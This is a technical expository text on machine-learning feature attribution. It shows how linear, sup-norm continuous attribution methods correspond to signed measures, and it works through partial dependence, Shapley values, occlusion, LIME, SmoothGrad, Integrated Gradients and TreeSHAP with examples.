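For example, a bank might approve an applicant exactly when their income is between 30,000 and 80,000 and their debts are at most 10,000. This rule is easy to explain because the applicant either meets each condition or doesn't. Real models are more complicated, but we can approximate them by weighted sums of boxes like this one and add up the scores by linearity.

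The construction assumes that every feature runs from 0 to 1. With two features, a box is R = (a, b] × (c, d], and its indicator function 1_R outputs 1 if a < x₁ ≤ b and c < x₂ ≤ d. The intervals leave out their left ends so that neighbouring boxes don't overlap, except that an interval starting at 0 includes 0.

### Scoring a single box

The obvious scoring rule, which gives a feature 1 if it lies in its interval and 0 if it doesn't, contradicts linearity. Cutting R at a height m between c and d gives a lower part, (a, b] × (c, m], and an upper part, (a, b] × (m, d]. The indicator functions of the two parts add up to 1_R, so a feature's scores for the parts must add up to its score for R. But if x₁ lies between a and b, feature 1 scores 1 for each part, which adds up to 2, and only 1 for R.

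Cutting R into n strips would raise the score to n, so the scores would grow without limit as the boxes got smaller. We can repair this by multiplying each feature's score by the side length of the box along the other feature:

φ₁(x, 1_R) = d − c if a < x₁ ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

φ₂(x, 1_R) = b − a if c < x₂ ≤ d, and 0 otherwise

The two halves now give feature 1 scores of m − c and d − m, which sum to d − c. Cutting the box along feature 1 doesn't change the total either, because x₁ lies in only one of the two pieces and that piece has the same height as R.

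The new score can also be read as the share of possible values of x₂ for which the model outputs 1, given the actual x₁. Suppose debts in the bank example can range from 0 to 40,000. A suitable income then scores 1/4, because the bank would approve an applicant with that income at a quarter of the possible debt levels. The income gets this score even if the bank rejects the applicant because their own debts are too high.

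Shapley's unanimity games and the monomials behind Integrated Gradients avoid this problem because no atom in either set is a weighted sum of the others, so we can give each one any score without contradiction. But a box is always a sum of smaller boxes, so its score must be the sum of theirs. We therefore can't keep the intuitive score of 1, even though the approach was meant to rest on scores we could choose.

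Instead of the side length, we could multiply by another additive quantity, such as the share of real applicants whose debts fall in the interval. The square of the side length wouldn't work, because cutting a side of length 1 in half would give 1/4 + 1/4 instead of 1.

### From boxes to a continuous model

Four steps now lead to the scores of any continuous model f with two features:

1. Score each box by the two formulas above.
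2. Divide the unit square into n × n equal boxes, and replace f inside each box by its value at the lower-left corner. This gives a step-shaped model fₙ = Σ f(i/n, j/n) · 1_Rᵢⱼ, where i and j run from 0 to n − 1 and Rᵢⱼ is the box whose lower-left corner is (i/n, j/n). Because f is continuous, the largest gap between fₙ and f shrinks to 0 as n grows.
3. Add up the scores by linearity. For feature 1, only the boxes in the column containing x₁ count, and each has height 1/n. If the column begins at k/n, the score is (1/n) · Σ f(k/n, j/n), with the sum running over j. This is the average of fₙ over the column.
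4. Let n grow. The column narrows to the vertical line through x₁, and the average becomes an integral.

The result is

φ₁(x, f) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

φ₂(x, f) = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy

A feature's score is therefore the model's average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the other feature varies uniformly from 0 to 1. This is partial dependence with a uniform distribution. It needs no baseline, and its scores are average outputs rather than shares of a difference between outputs. A model that always outputs 5 therefore gets scores of (5, 5), although it uses neither feature.

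### The scores of x₁²·x₂

At the input (1, 1), the two integrals are

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ 1² · y dy = 1/2

φ₂ = ∫₀¹ y² · 1 dy = 1/3

Here x₁ scores 1/2 because x₂ is 1/2 on average, and x₂ scores 1/3 because x₁² is 1/3 on average. The scores add up to 5/6 instead of 1. Baseline Shapley also gives x₁ a score of 1/2, but it does so by dividing one unit of output equally between the two features.

We can check these scores by hand on a 2 × 2 grid. The function is 0 at the lower-left corners of three boxes, (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), and 1/8 at the lower-left corner of the fourth, (1/2, 1/2). The step-shaped model therefore outputs 1/8 in the upper-right box and 0 elsewhere. The input (1, 1) lies in that box, whose sides are 1/2 long, so each feature scores 1/8 · 1/2 = 1/16.

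These scores are much too low, because x₁²·x₂ rises in both features and so takes its smallest value in each box at the lower-left corner. If we use the upper-right corners instead, the right-hand column contains the values 1/2 and 1, which average 3/4. The top row contains 1/4 and 1, which average 5/8. The exact scores must lie between the two estimates, and finer grids bring the estimates together:

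| Grid | Scores from lower-left corners | Scores from upper-right corners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | (0.063, 0.063) | (0.750, 0.625) |
| 10 × 10 | (0.365, 0.257) | (0.550, 0.385) |
| 100 × 100 | (0.485, 0.325) | (0.505, 0.338) |
| Limit | (0.500, 0.333) | (0.500, 0.333) |

At any other input, the scores are (x₁²/2, x₂/3). The score of x₁ doesn't depend on the value of x₂, so it is still 1/2 at (1, 0), even though the output there is 0.

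### The general theorem

The uniform average is one way to score boxes. In general, we can choose a signed measure μᵢ,ₓ for each feature i and input x, and define the score of a box as the weight μᵢ,ₓ gives it. Signed measures are additive, so when we cut a box into pieces, the scores of the pieces add up to the score of the box. In the two-feature example, the measure for feature 1 spreads a total weight of 1 evenly along the vertical line through x₁. The score of a box is then the length of the line inside it, which is d − c if the line crosses the box and 0 if it doesn't.

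Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that these choices determine everything else. Suppose an attribution method is linear and sup-norm continuous, and gives every box R the score

φᵢ(x, 1_R) = μᵢ,ₓ(R)

Then the score of every continuous model f is

φᵢ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμᵢ,ₓ(y)

The integral adds up the model's outputs at all inputs y, each multiplied by its weight. The proof follows the same four steps with d-dimensional boxes.

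The proof describes the weights by a function G, where G(a, c) is the weight of the box that stretches from (0, 0) to (a, c). The weight of any other box follows from the values of G at its four corners:

μ((a, b] × (c, d]) = G(b, d) − G(a, d) − G(b, c) + G(a, c)

For the vertical line through x₁, G(a, c) is c if a is at least x₁, and 0 otherwise. If the line crosses the box, the formula gives d − 0 − c + 0 = d − c, which is the length of the line inside the box. Taimeskhanov and Garreau restate the theorem in terms of measures because it is often hard to see what a particular G means.

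Additivity isn't enough; the total weight, ignoring signs, must also be finite. Suppose we scored feature 1 by g(d) − g(c) instead of d − c, where g(y) = y·sin(1/y) and g(0) = 0. These scores add up correctly when we cut a box. But g rises and falls infinitely often near 0, and the sizes of these rises and falls add up to infinity. A step-shaped model that outputs 1 on many of the rises and −1 on many of the falls could then have an arbitrarily large score, even though its output stays between −1 and 1.

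The grid is useful for the proof but not for computing scores. With 100 features, even two intervals per feature give 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the measure is a probability distribution, so we can instead draw random inputs from it and average the model's outputs. Taimeskhanov and Garreau use such draws for models with many features. To score x₁ in x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), we hold x₁ at 1 and draw x₂ at random. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is about 0.003.

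### Sup-norm continuity

The last of the four steps requires the scores of fₙ to approach the scores of f, which sup-norm continuity guarantees. The sup-norm distance between two models is the largest gap between their outputs over all possible inputs. Sup-norm continuity means that if this distance shrinks to 0, the gap between the models' scores does too.

Gradient×Input shows why we need the condition. Every fₙ is constant inside each box, so its gradient there is 0 and both features score 0, however fine the grid. But the model x₁²·x₂ has scores (2, 1) at (1, 1), so the scores of fₙ don't converge to the scores of the model.

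Integrated Gradients isn't sup-norm continuous either. Adding the ripple 0.001 · sin(10,000 · (x₁ − x₂)) to x₁²·x₂ changes the output by at most 0.001 at any input. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the ripple has a slope of 10 in x₁ and −10 in x₂. The Integrated Gradients scores therefore change from (0.67, 0.33) to (10.67, −9.67), while the averages from the box construction change by at most 0.001.

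For a linear method, sup-norm continuity at a given input is equivalent to the Lipschitz condition that Taimeskhanov and Garreau use to bound the distance from Gradient×Input.

A linear method satisfies the condition automatically if it never gives a negative score to a model whose output is never negative. The uniform averages are of this kind. If the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε, then f − g lies between −ε and ε, so by linearity the scores of f and g differ by at most ε times the score of the model that always outputs 1.

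Sup-norm continuity is stronger than implementation invariance, although Taimeskhanov and Garreau describe it as a weak version. Two networks that compute the same function are at distance 0, so continuity forces them to have equal scores. It also limits how much the scores can differ when the functions are nearly the same.

They also suggest replacing it with a pointwise condition for most of their results. Under this condition, if the outputs of a sequence of models approach those of f at every input, the scores must also approach those of f. Their own two-feature example fails this condition for a sequence of models in which the nth model is 0 except for a triangular spike in x₂, with a height of n and a base from 0 to 2/n. As n grows, the output at any fixed input eventually becomes 0 and stays there, so the limiting model is 0 everywhere and feature 1 scores 0 for it. But the area of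 the spike is always 1, so feature 1 scores 1 for every model in the sequence.

Methods that remove features satisfy sup-norm continuity. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that if the outputs of two models differ by at most ε, their score vectors are at most 2√d·ε apart. This holds for occlusion and Shapley values, whether absent features take baseline values or values from the marginal distribution. Each score is an average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and each of the two terms can change by at most ε, so each score can change by at most 2ε.

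With two features, occlusion can reach the bound of 2√2·ε. Baseline Shapley can't exceed 2ε, because no change to the model pushes both scores to their limit at once. Lin and colleagues point out that, as a practical consequence, compressing a model should barely change its attributions if it barely changes its outputs.

However, the outputs have to stay close on all inputs, including inputs that never occur. If we instead measure distance by the average squared difference over the data, continuity depends on the value function. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves that scores based on the conditional value function are continuous under this distance, but marginal scores can be discontinuous. For example, the distance on the data between the earlier models x₂² and x₂² + (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 5) is 0, but their marginal scores differ.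 Their sup-norm distance is at least 16, because their outputs differ by 16 at the input (5, 1).

### The Riesz–Markov theorem

So far we have chosen a measure and derived an attribution method from it. The Riesz–Markov theorem works in the opposite direction. Frigyes Riesz proved it in 1909 for continuous functions on an interval, and Andrey Markov and Shizuo Kakutani later extended it to more general spaces. Applied to attribution, it guarantees that every linear and sup-norm continuous method has the form

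φᵢ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμᵢ,ₓ(y)

for all continuous models f, with exactly one finite signed measure for each feature and input. This is true even if the method's designer never thought about boxes or measures.

We can find the measure by testing the method on simple models. The indicator function of a box isn't continuous, so we use a plateau that equals 1 inside the box and falls steeply to 0 around its edges. For example, occlusion with a zero baseline gives feature 1 the score f(x₁, x₂) − f(0, x₂). A plateau that covers the input (x₁, x₂) but not the point (0, x₂) scores 1. A plateau that covers only (0, x₂) scores −1, and one that covers both or neither scores 0. The measure therefore puts a weight of 1 on the input and a weight of −1 on the point (0, x₂). The absolute values of the weights sum to 2, which is also the most the score can change per unit of change in the model's output.

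Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that, in their framework, attributing a prediction to features is equivalent to choosing a family of measures. The measure may depend freely on the feature and the input, but not on the model. This excludes methods that use the model to choose which outputs to compare. Whether LIME is excluded depends on how it is set up, as Fanale (2026) explains in *GRALIS*. If we fix the altered copies of the input in advance and use an ordinary or ridge regression, each LIME coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs. If LIME first selects a few features to keep, the selection depends on the model, so the method is no longer linear in the model's outputs.

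The theorem also leaves the choice of measure open. If we swapped the measures of income and debts, for example, the method would still be linear and sup-norm continuous, but each feature would get the other's score.

*RKHS-SHAP* (2021) uses a related theorem of Riesz's about Hilbert spaces, which are vector spaces with an inner product. It applies the theorem to kernel methods, whose models belong to such a space. Each Shapley value is a linear and continuous function of the model, so it corresponds to one fixed element of the space. That element is a weighted sum of the terms in Shapley's formula.

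Fanale uses the Hilbert-space theorem for a wider class of methods, also without assuming completeness. Fanale starts with a list of a feature's contributions, such as the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for all sets S, or the partial derivatives along a path. Any score that is linear and continuous in these contributions must be a weighted sum or integral of them, with unique weights. Because the contributions can be derivatives, this result covers Integrated Gradients, which sup-norm continuity rules out. But we must first decide what counts as a contribution, and each method needs its own list, whereas in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's version every method uses the model's outputs.

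## Which known methods each atomic attribution recovers

The Riesz–Markov theorem guarantees a measure for every linear and sup-norm continuous method, but it doesn't identify the measure for a given method. Taimeskhanov and Garreau match measures to five known scores, and short calculations give the measures for occlusion, Shapley values and LIME. Methods that remove features fit the framework for every continuous model. Gradient methods fit only after smoothing, on restricted classes of models such as linear ones, or under a stricter notion of closeness that compares the models' derivatives as well as their outputs.

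In the table below, a point mass is a measure that puts all its weight on a single input. For example, integrating f against a point mass of weight 1/2 at the input z gives f(z)/2. The first five rows come from Taimeskhanov and Garreau, and the other rows are direct calculations. The last column is the sum of the signed weights, which is also the score of a model that always outputs 1.

| Method | Measure for feature i | Score of feature i | Total weight |
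|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | Distribution of the data that share the value xᵢ | Average output over those data | 1 |
| Product of marginals | xᵢ fixed, each other feature drawn separately | Average output over the draws | 1 |
| Partial dependence | xᵢ fixed, the other features drawn together | Average output over the draws | 1 |
| Coefficient of a linear model | Weight 2 spread evenly over the inputs (0, …, y, …, 0), with y in place i running from 0 to 1 | wᵢ | 2 |
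| Coefficient times value | Point mass of 1 at (0, …, xᵢ, …, 0) | wᵢxᵢ | 1 |
| Occlusion | Point mass of 1 at x, and of −1 at x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ | Drop in output | 0 |
| Baseline Shapley | Point masses at the corners of the box between x′ and x | Average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders | 0 |
| LIME without feature selection | Point mass at each altered copy | Weighted sum of the outputs | 0 |
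| SmoothGrad | Bell curve around x, times (yᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² | Average gradient | 0 |

### Averages with one feature held fixed

The first three rows differ only in how they fill in the other features. The earlier bank requires an income between 30,000 and 80,000 and debts of at most 10,000. For an applicant with an income in that range, partial dependence gives income a score equal to the share of all applicants whose debts are at most 10,000. The conditional expectation uses the share among applicants with the same income. This score is lower if applicants with that income are more likely than applicants overall to have debts above 10,000.

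With two features, the product of marginals is the same as partial dependence, because there is only one other feature to draw. With three features, all three averages can differ. Suppose the model is x₁·x₂·x₃ and the data are (0, 0, 0) or (1, 1, 1) with equal probability. At the input (1, 1, 1), the scores of x₁ are:

- Conditional expectation: 1, because x₁ = 1 occurs only together with x₂ = x₃ = 1.
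- Partial dependence: 1/2, because x₂ and x₃ are both 1 in half of the data.
- Product of marginals: 1/4, because separate draws make both of them 1 only a quarter of the time.

If the features are independent, the three averages agree.

Each of these averages is the value function with only feature i present, v({i}). This differs from a SHAP score, which compares the value function across many groups of features. The averages also don't subtract the average output, so unused features can get non-zero scores. Subtracting the data distribution from the measure corrects this, because it subtracts the average output from every score. Herbinger and colleagues call the result the pure effect.

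The correction doesn't help the conditional expectation. In the earlier example with the model x₂² and the rare input (5, 5), the average output is about 2.5, but the model outputs 25 on the data with x₁ = 5. The unused feature x₁ therefore still scores 22.5.

### Occlusion, Shapley values and their relatives

Occlusion compares two outputs, so its measure has two point masses. Baseline Shapley averages many such comparisons. With two features, the score of x₁ is

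φ₁ = ½ · [f(x₁, x′₂) − f(x′₁, x′₂)] + ½ · [f(x₁, x₂) − f(x′₁, x₂)]

The measure has a weight of 1/2 at each of the two corners where feature 1 has its actual value, and −1/2 at each of the two corners where it has its baseline value.

To score a box for a feature, we add up that feature's weights at the corners inside the box. For example, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), a box that contains only the corners (1, 0) and (1, 1) scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 + 1/2 = 0 for feature 2. This makes sense because whether a corner lies in the box depends only on x₁.

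With d features, consider the corner where the s features in a group S have their actual values. Lin and colleagues list its weight for several methods. For the Shapley value it is

(s − 1)! (d − s)! / d! if S contains i

−s! (d − s − 1)! / d! if it doesn't

If absent features come from data instead of a single baseline, we replace each point mass with a distribution. The marginal version spreads each corner's weight over inputs that keep the original values for the features in S and take the rest from the data. The conditional version spreads it over the data points that match the original input on S. Both measures are finite and don't depend on the model, so both versions of SHAP fit the framework, even though the conditional version violates the dummy axiom.

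The measure also shows which outputs a score depends on. In the conditional version, all the weight lies on inputs that occur in the data, so models that agree on the data get equal scores. Lin and colleagues call this strong implementation invariance and the ordinary version weak. In an experiment with synthetic data, they built logistic regression classifiers that barely differed on the data. The conditional scores changed less between classifiers than the baseline or marginal scores did.

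Other weights at the same corners give other methods. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all groups S without i instead of over all orders. Each corner's weight is 1/2^(d−1) if the corner includes i and −1/2^(d−1) if it doesn't. RISE, a method for images, hides random parts of the image and averages the output over the cases in which feature i stays visible. The version that Lin and colleagues analyse keeps the positive Banzhaf weights and drops the negative ones.

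For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, only one corner has a non-zero output, so each score equals the weight the method gives that corner. Occlusion gives each feature 1, Shapley gives 1/3, and Banzhaf and RISE both give 1/4. The Banzhaf scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1, so the Banzhaf value isn't complete.

The weights determine how errors in the model's outputs affect the scores. The error limit of 2ε given earlier for occlusion and Shapley scores also holds for Banzhaf scores, although an occlusion score depends on two outputs and a Shapley or Banzhaf score depends on 2ᵈ. For RISE, the limit is ε.

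Lin and colleagues therefore also measure the overall error as the square root of the sum of squared errors at all corners. With ten features, the error in the vector of scores can be up to 3.3 times this overall error for occlusion, 0.45 times for Shapley and 0.06 times for Banzhaf. They prove that Banzhaf has the smallest factor among symmetric methods whose scores always lie between the feature's smallest and largest contribution. If we require completeness instead of symmetry, Shapley has the smallest factor.

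### LIME

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) writes the coefficients that LIME fits, without a penalty on their size, as

β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

Each row of Z describes one altered copy of the input, W contains the copies' weights, based on their closeness to the input, and y contains the model's outputs for the copies. Only y depends on the model, so the measure for each coefficient has one point mass at each copy.

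Suppose there is one feature, and the copies are x − h, x and x + h with equal weights. The fitted slope is

[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / (2h)

The measure has a weight of 1/(2h) at the upper copy, −1/(2h) at the lower one and 0 at x itself. For the model x³ at x = 1 with h = 0.1, the slope is (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, close to the gradient of 3.

The options we choose can break linearity. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), LIME by default uses ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients but keeps them linear in y. LIME can also use the Lasso, which penalizes their absolute values and isn't linear. In simple cases, the Lasso moves every coefficient towards 0 by a fixed amount and stops at 0. If that amount is 1, two models that each have a coefficient of 0.8 both get a score of 0, but their sum has a coefficient of 1.6 and gets a score of 0.6.

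LIME also draws its copies at random, so each run has a different measure. In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), the scores for the sum of two random forests matched the sum of their separate scores only up to sampling noise. The scores would match exactly if all the explanations used the same copies.

With suitable copies and weights, LIME can reproduce the methods above. Suppose the copies are the input itself and the d inputs with one feature removed. A linear model with an intercept has d + 1 coefficients, so it fits these d + 1 outputs exactly, and the d feature coefficients are the occlusion scores. All the corners with equal weights give the Banzhaf values, and all the corners with KernelSHAP's weights give the Shapley values. Lin and colleagues report that LIME's default settings for tabular, image and text data come close to limiting cases of this kind.

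### The coefficients of a linear model

For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, two natural scores for feature i are the coefficient wᵢ, which is the gradient, and the product wᵢxᵢ, which is Gradient×Input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a measure for each.

We can recover wᵢ by setting all the other features to 0, averaging the output as the value y of feature i varies from 0 to 1, and doubling the result, because the average of wᵢ·y over this range is wᵢ/2. We can recover wᵢxᵢ by setting the other features to 0 and keeping feature i at its actual value, xᵢ.

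Both recipes assume that the model has no intercept, the constant b that most linear models add to the sum. With an intercept, the first recipe gives

2 · ∫₀¹ (wᵢ·y + b) dy = wᵢ + 2b

and the second gives wᵢxᵢ + b. For example, the model x₁ − 2x₂ + 3 has coefficients (1, −2), but the first recipe gives scores of (7, 4). The second feature gets a positive score although it lowers the output.

In real models the intercept can dominate the scores. The linear model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained on the diabetes data has an intercept of 154.15 and coefficients of 399 for body mass index, 291 for a blood measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. The first recipe would add 308.3 to each coefficient, giving scores of 707.3, 599.3 and 313.2, and each of the seven unused features would score 308.3. (The features in that dataset don't run from 0 to 1, but the arithmetic is the same.) The features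 keep their order because every score rises by the same amount, but blood pressure, which the model barely uses, now scores about 44% as much as body mass index instead of about 1%.

The problem arises because a constant b adds b times a measure's total weight to the score, and the total weights here are 2 and 1. We can fix this by adding a point mass of −2 or −1, respectively, at the input where all the features are 0. The second recipe then becomes f(0, …, xᵢ, …, 0) − f(0, …, 0), the effect of switching on feature i alone, and it gives wᵢxᵢ for any intercept.

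Even the corrected measures recover the gradient scores only on linear models. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1), but both measures give (0, 0) because setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0. Many other measures also agree with Gradient×Input on linear models, including occlusion and Baseline Shapley with a zero baseline. Recovering wᵢxᵢ is therefore little evidence of how a measure will score a nonlinear model.

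### Why no finite measure gives the gradient

For every smooth model, the slope that LIME fitted to three copies approaches the gradient as h shrinks to 0. But the two point masses have weights of 1/(2h) and −1/(2h), whose absolute values add up to 10 for h = 0.1 and to 1,000 for h = 0.001. This sum grows without bound, so there is no finite measure in the limit.

No other finite measure can work either. Consider the models

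fₙ(y) = sin(n²·(y₁ − x₁)) / n

The outputs of the functions fₙ never exceed 1/n in size. If the absolute weights of a measure add up to V, the score of fₙ is at most V/n in size, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. But the derivative of fₙ at x is n, so the score can't equal the derivative for every n. The same argument rules out Gradient×Input whenever xᵢ isn't 0.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line, and we might hope that this averaging removes the problem. The earlier ripple example showed that a tiny change in the model can still change its scores a lot. To prove that no finite measure gives these scores, we need a sequence of such ripples:

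gₙ(y) = sin(n²·(y₁ − y₂)) / n

As in the earlier example, the slopes are constant along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Here they are n and −n, so Integrated Gradients gives scores of (n, −n), while the outputs shrink towards 0.

For n = 10, Baseline Shapley, which uses only the outputs at the corners, gives about (−0.05, 0.05) instead of (10, −10).

The sum of the Integrated Gradients scores does have a finite measure. By completeness, the sum is f(x) − f(x′), so the measure puts a weight of 1 on the input and −1 on the baseline. If only one feature differs from the baseline, it receives the whole sum, and Integrated Gradients equals occlusion. If two or more features differ, the division of the sum among them depends on the slopes of f, and their individual scores have no finite measure.

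Gradient methods are also undefined for some continuous models, such as max(x₁, x₂) where x₁ = x₂. This is connected to their lack of continuity in the sup norm. Proving that a linear rule can cover all continuous models and still violate sup-norm continuity requires the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them, so no explicit formula can define such a rule.

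On a narrower class of models, a finite measure can sometimes reproduce the gradient. The function f(x) = x₁²·x₂ is quadratic in x₁, and for quadratics the formula [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h) gives the exact slope for every nonzero h. At the input (1/2, 1), stepping h = 1/2 in x₁ gives f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1, which is the correct slope. Linear models are the simplest class on which this works. It fails for a class that contains functions that oscillate arbitrarily fast.

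### SmoothGrad

Smoothing the model removes the fast ripples. If we average the derivative of a one-feature model evenly over the interval from x − h to x + h, we get

(1/2h) · ∫ f′(y) dy = [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / (2h)

This is the slope from the LIME example again. The average derivative depends only on two outputs, so it has a finite measure.

SmoothGrad averages over Gaussian noise instead. Let p(y) be the bell-shaped density of the noisy copies, with its centre at x and a standard deviation of σ in each feature. We can derive the measure in three steps:

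1. SmoothGrad's score, with enough copies, is φᵢ = ∫ ∂f/∂yᵢ(y) · p(y) dy.
2. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p and changes the sign: φᵢ = −∫ f(y) · ∂p/∂yᵢ(y) dy. The boundary term vanishes because p falls to 0 much faster than a typical model grows.
3. The derivative of the bell curve is ∂p/∂yᵢ = −(yᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² · p(y).

The result is

φᵢ = ∫ f(y) · (yᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² · p(y) dy

This is a weighted integral of the model's outputs. The weights are positive where feature i is above its actual value and negative where it is below. Their absolute values add up to √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. For σ = 0.1 this is about 8, so changing every output by at most 0.01 changes a score by at most 0.08. The bound gets weaker as σ decreases. At σ = 0, SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient and the measure no longer exists.

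The noisy copies can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 that Taimeskhanov and Garreau assume for each feature. This is harmless if the model also gives outputs there, as a neural network does. If we cut off the noise at the edges of the range, integration by parts adds some weight to the measure at the edges, but the measure stays finite.

For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1), SmoothGrad gives x₁ a score of 2, the same as the gradient. It gives x₂ a score of 1 + σ² instead of the gradient's 1, because x₂'s slope is y₁² and the noise adds σ² to the average of y₁². With σ = 0.5, the scores are (2, 1.25). For the ripple g₁₀, whose slopes are 10 and −10 at (1, 1), SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 gives scores close to 0.

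We can also smooth a model and then apply Integrated Gradients. The measure is again finite, with absolute weights that add up to at most 0.8/σ times the change in the feature. But the scores add up to the difference between two smoothed outputs. For x₁²·x₂ with a zero baseline, the scores are 2/3 and 1/3 + σ², so with σ = 0.5 they add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

### SmoothGrad as a version of LIME

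*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that one version of LIME, called C-LIME, gives the same scores as SmoothGrad, even though SmoothGrad uses gradients and LIME uses only outputs. C-LIME draws its copies from the same bell curve as SmoothGrad and fits an ordinary linear regression. Unlike LIME's default implementation, it doesn't group feature values into bins. It also doesn't weight the copies by their closeness to x, because most are already close.

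The proof compares two formulas. When the features of the copies vary independently, the regression coefficient of feature i is the covariance between the feature and the output, divided by the variance of the feature. The average value of yᵢ is xᵢ, so this coefficient is

cov(yᵢ, f(y)) / σ² = ∫ f(y) · (yᵢ − xᵢ)/σ² · p(y) dy

This is exactly the integral we found for SmoothGrad, so the two methods have the same measure. The equality also holds if the noise in different features is correlated, with the covariance matrix Σ in place of σ²:

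φ = Σ⁻¹ cov(y, f(y))

Ridge regression with a penalty λ replaces Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. If the noise is independent with variance σ², this multiplies every score by σ²/(σ² + λ) and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The theorem equating SmoothGrad and C-LIME is stated for any function, but it fails for models whose output jumps. Suppose a model with one feature outputs 1 when y ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and we explain it at x = 0 with σ = 1. The derivative is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives 0. C-LIME fits a line to outputs that rise from 0 to 1 and gives a slope of about 0.40. Integration by parts fails here because the derivative leaves out the jump. The equality therefore holds for ReLU networks, which have kinks but no jumps, but not for random forests, whose outputs change only in jumps. SmoothGrad gives every feature in a random forest a score of 0,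 while C-LIME still gives useful scores.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME also agree only in the limit of many copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* bounds the number of copies each needs to get close to its limit, and the bound for C-LIME has an extra factor of d. One reason to expect a difference is that each copy gives SmoothGrad a whole gradient of d numbers, but C-LIME's regression only one output.

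In experiments, the methods needed far fewer copies than the bounds suggest. The tests used small neural networks trained on simulated data, Polish company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, with at most 15 features. The average distance between the two explanations became small with as few as 100 copies, and SmoothGrad settled faster than C-LIME. Both also settled faster with less noise, although the theoretical bound for C-LIME grows as the noise shrinks. According to the paper, this growth may come from the worst-case assumptions in its proof.

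### Comparing derivatives as well as outputs

We can also leave the model unsmoothed and count two models as close only if both their outputs and their partial derivatives are close at every input. The ripples gₙ are then no longer close to 0, because their slopes reach n. The gradient and Integrated Gradients are continuous under this definition. If no partial derivative changes by more than ε, a gradient score changes by at most ε, and an Integrated Gradients score changes by at most ε times the change in the feature.

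The gradient and Integrated Gradients both have simple measures, but these apply to the derivative ∂f/∂yᵢ instead of the output. The gradient uses a point mass at x. Integrated Gradients spreads a weight of xᵢ − x′ᵢ evenly along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x.

After this change, boxes no longer work as atoms, because finer grids bring the outputs of a step-shaped model closer to those of f but don't bring its derivatives closer to f's derivatives. Monomials work because polynomials can approximate both a smooth model and its derivatives. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn used monomials as atoms for Integrated Gradients.

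The stricter condition also excludes ReLU networks, which have no derivative at their kinks. It gives a weaker guarantee to someone who compresses a network and checks only that its outputs have barely changed, because the slopes, and therefore the gradient scores, may have changed much more.

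## Exact formulas for trees and ReLU networks, and choosing a measure by a target

Once we choose a measure, each score is an integral of the model's outputs, which we usually have to estimate by sampling. For decision trees and ReLU networks, the integral reduces to a finite sum that we can write exactly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive this sum and also ask which measure best meets a given target.

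### Trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether x₁ is above 1/2, and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. Each question limits one feature, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. A tree is therefore already a weighted sum of indicator functions. If the leaf with box P has the value c_P, linearity gives

φᵢ(x, f) = Σ c_P · μᵢ,ₓ(P)

A tree's boxes are fixed, so we don't need sup-norm continuity here, which we used only to let the boxes shrink. A random forest averages many trees, so its scores are the averages of the trees' scores.

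For example, suppose a tree outputs 0 if x₁ ≤ 1/2. Otherwise, it outputs 4 if x₂ ≤ 1/4 and 8 if x₂ > 1/4. At the input (0.8, 0.6), it outputs 8. A quarter of the vertical line through x₁ = 0.8 lies in the box with value 4 and the rest in the box with value 8, so uniform partial dependence gives x₁ a score of 1 + 6 = 7. Half of the horizontal line through x₂ = 0.6 lies in the box with value 0 and half in the box with value 8, so x₂ scores 4.

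### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for trees. Calculating them directly means going through every subset of the M features, which takes on the order of T·L·M·2ᴹ steps for T trees with L leaves each, according to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reduces this to T·L·D², where D is the depth of the trees. With 30 features and a depth of 6, this replaces a factor of about 32 billion (M·2ᴹ) with a factor of 36 (D²). The algorithm goes down each tree once and tracks what share of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf, keeping the sizes separate because Shapley's weights depend on them.

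Sarpong and Commey distinguish two versions of TreeSHAP, which use different value functions. The interventional version uses the marginal value function, so it is the sum over leaves above, with the Baseline Shapley measure averaged over a set of reference inputs. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains how it works one leaf at a time. Suppose that reaching a leaf requires p features to have their actual values and q features to have their baseline values, while the other features make no difference. The other features are dummies and score 0. Each of the p features gets the leaf's value times

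(p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!

and each of the q features gets the leaf's value times

−p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

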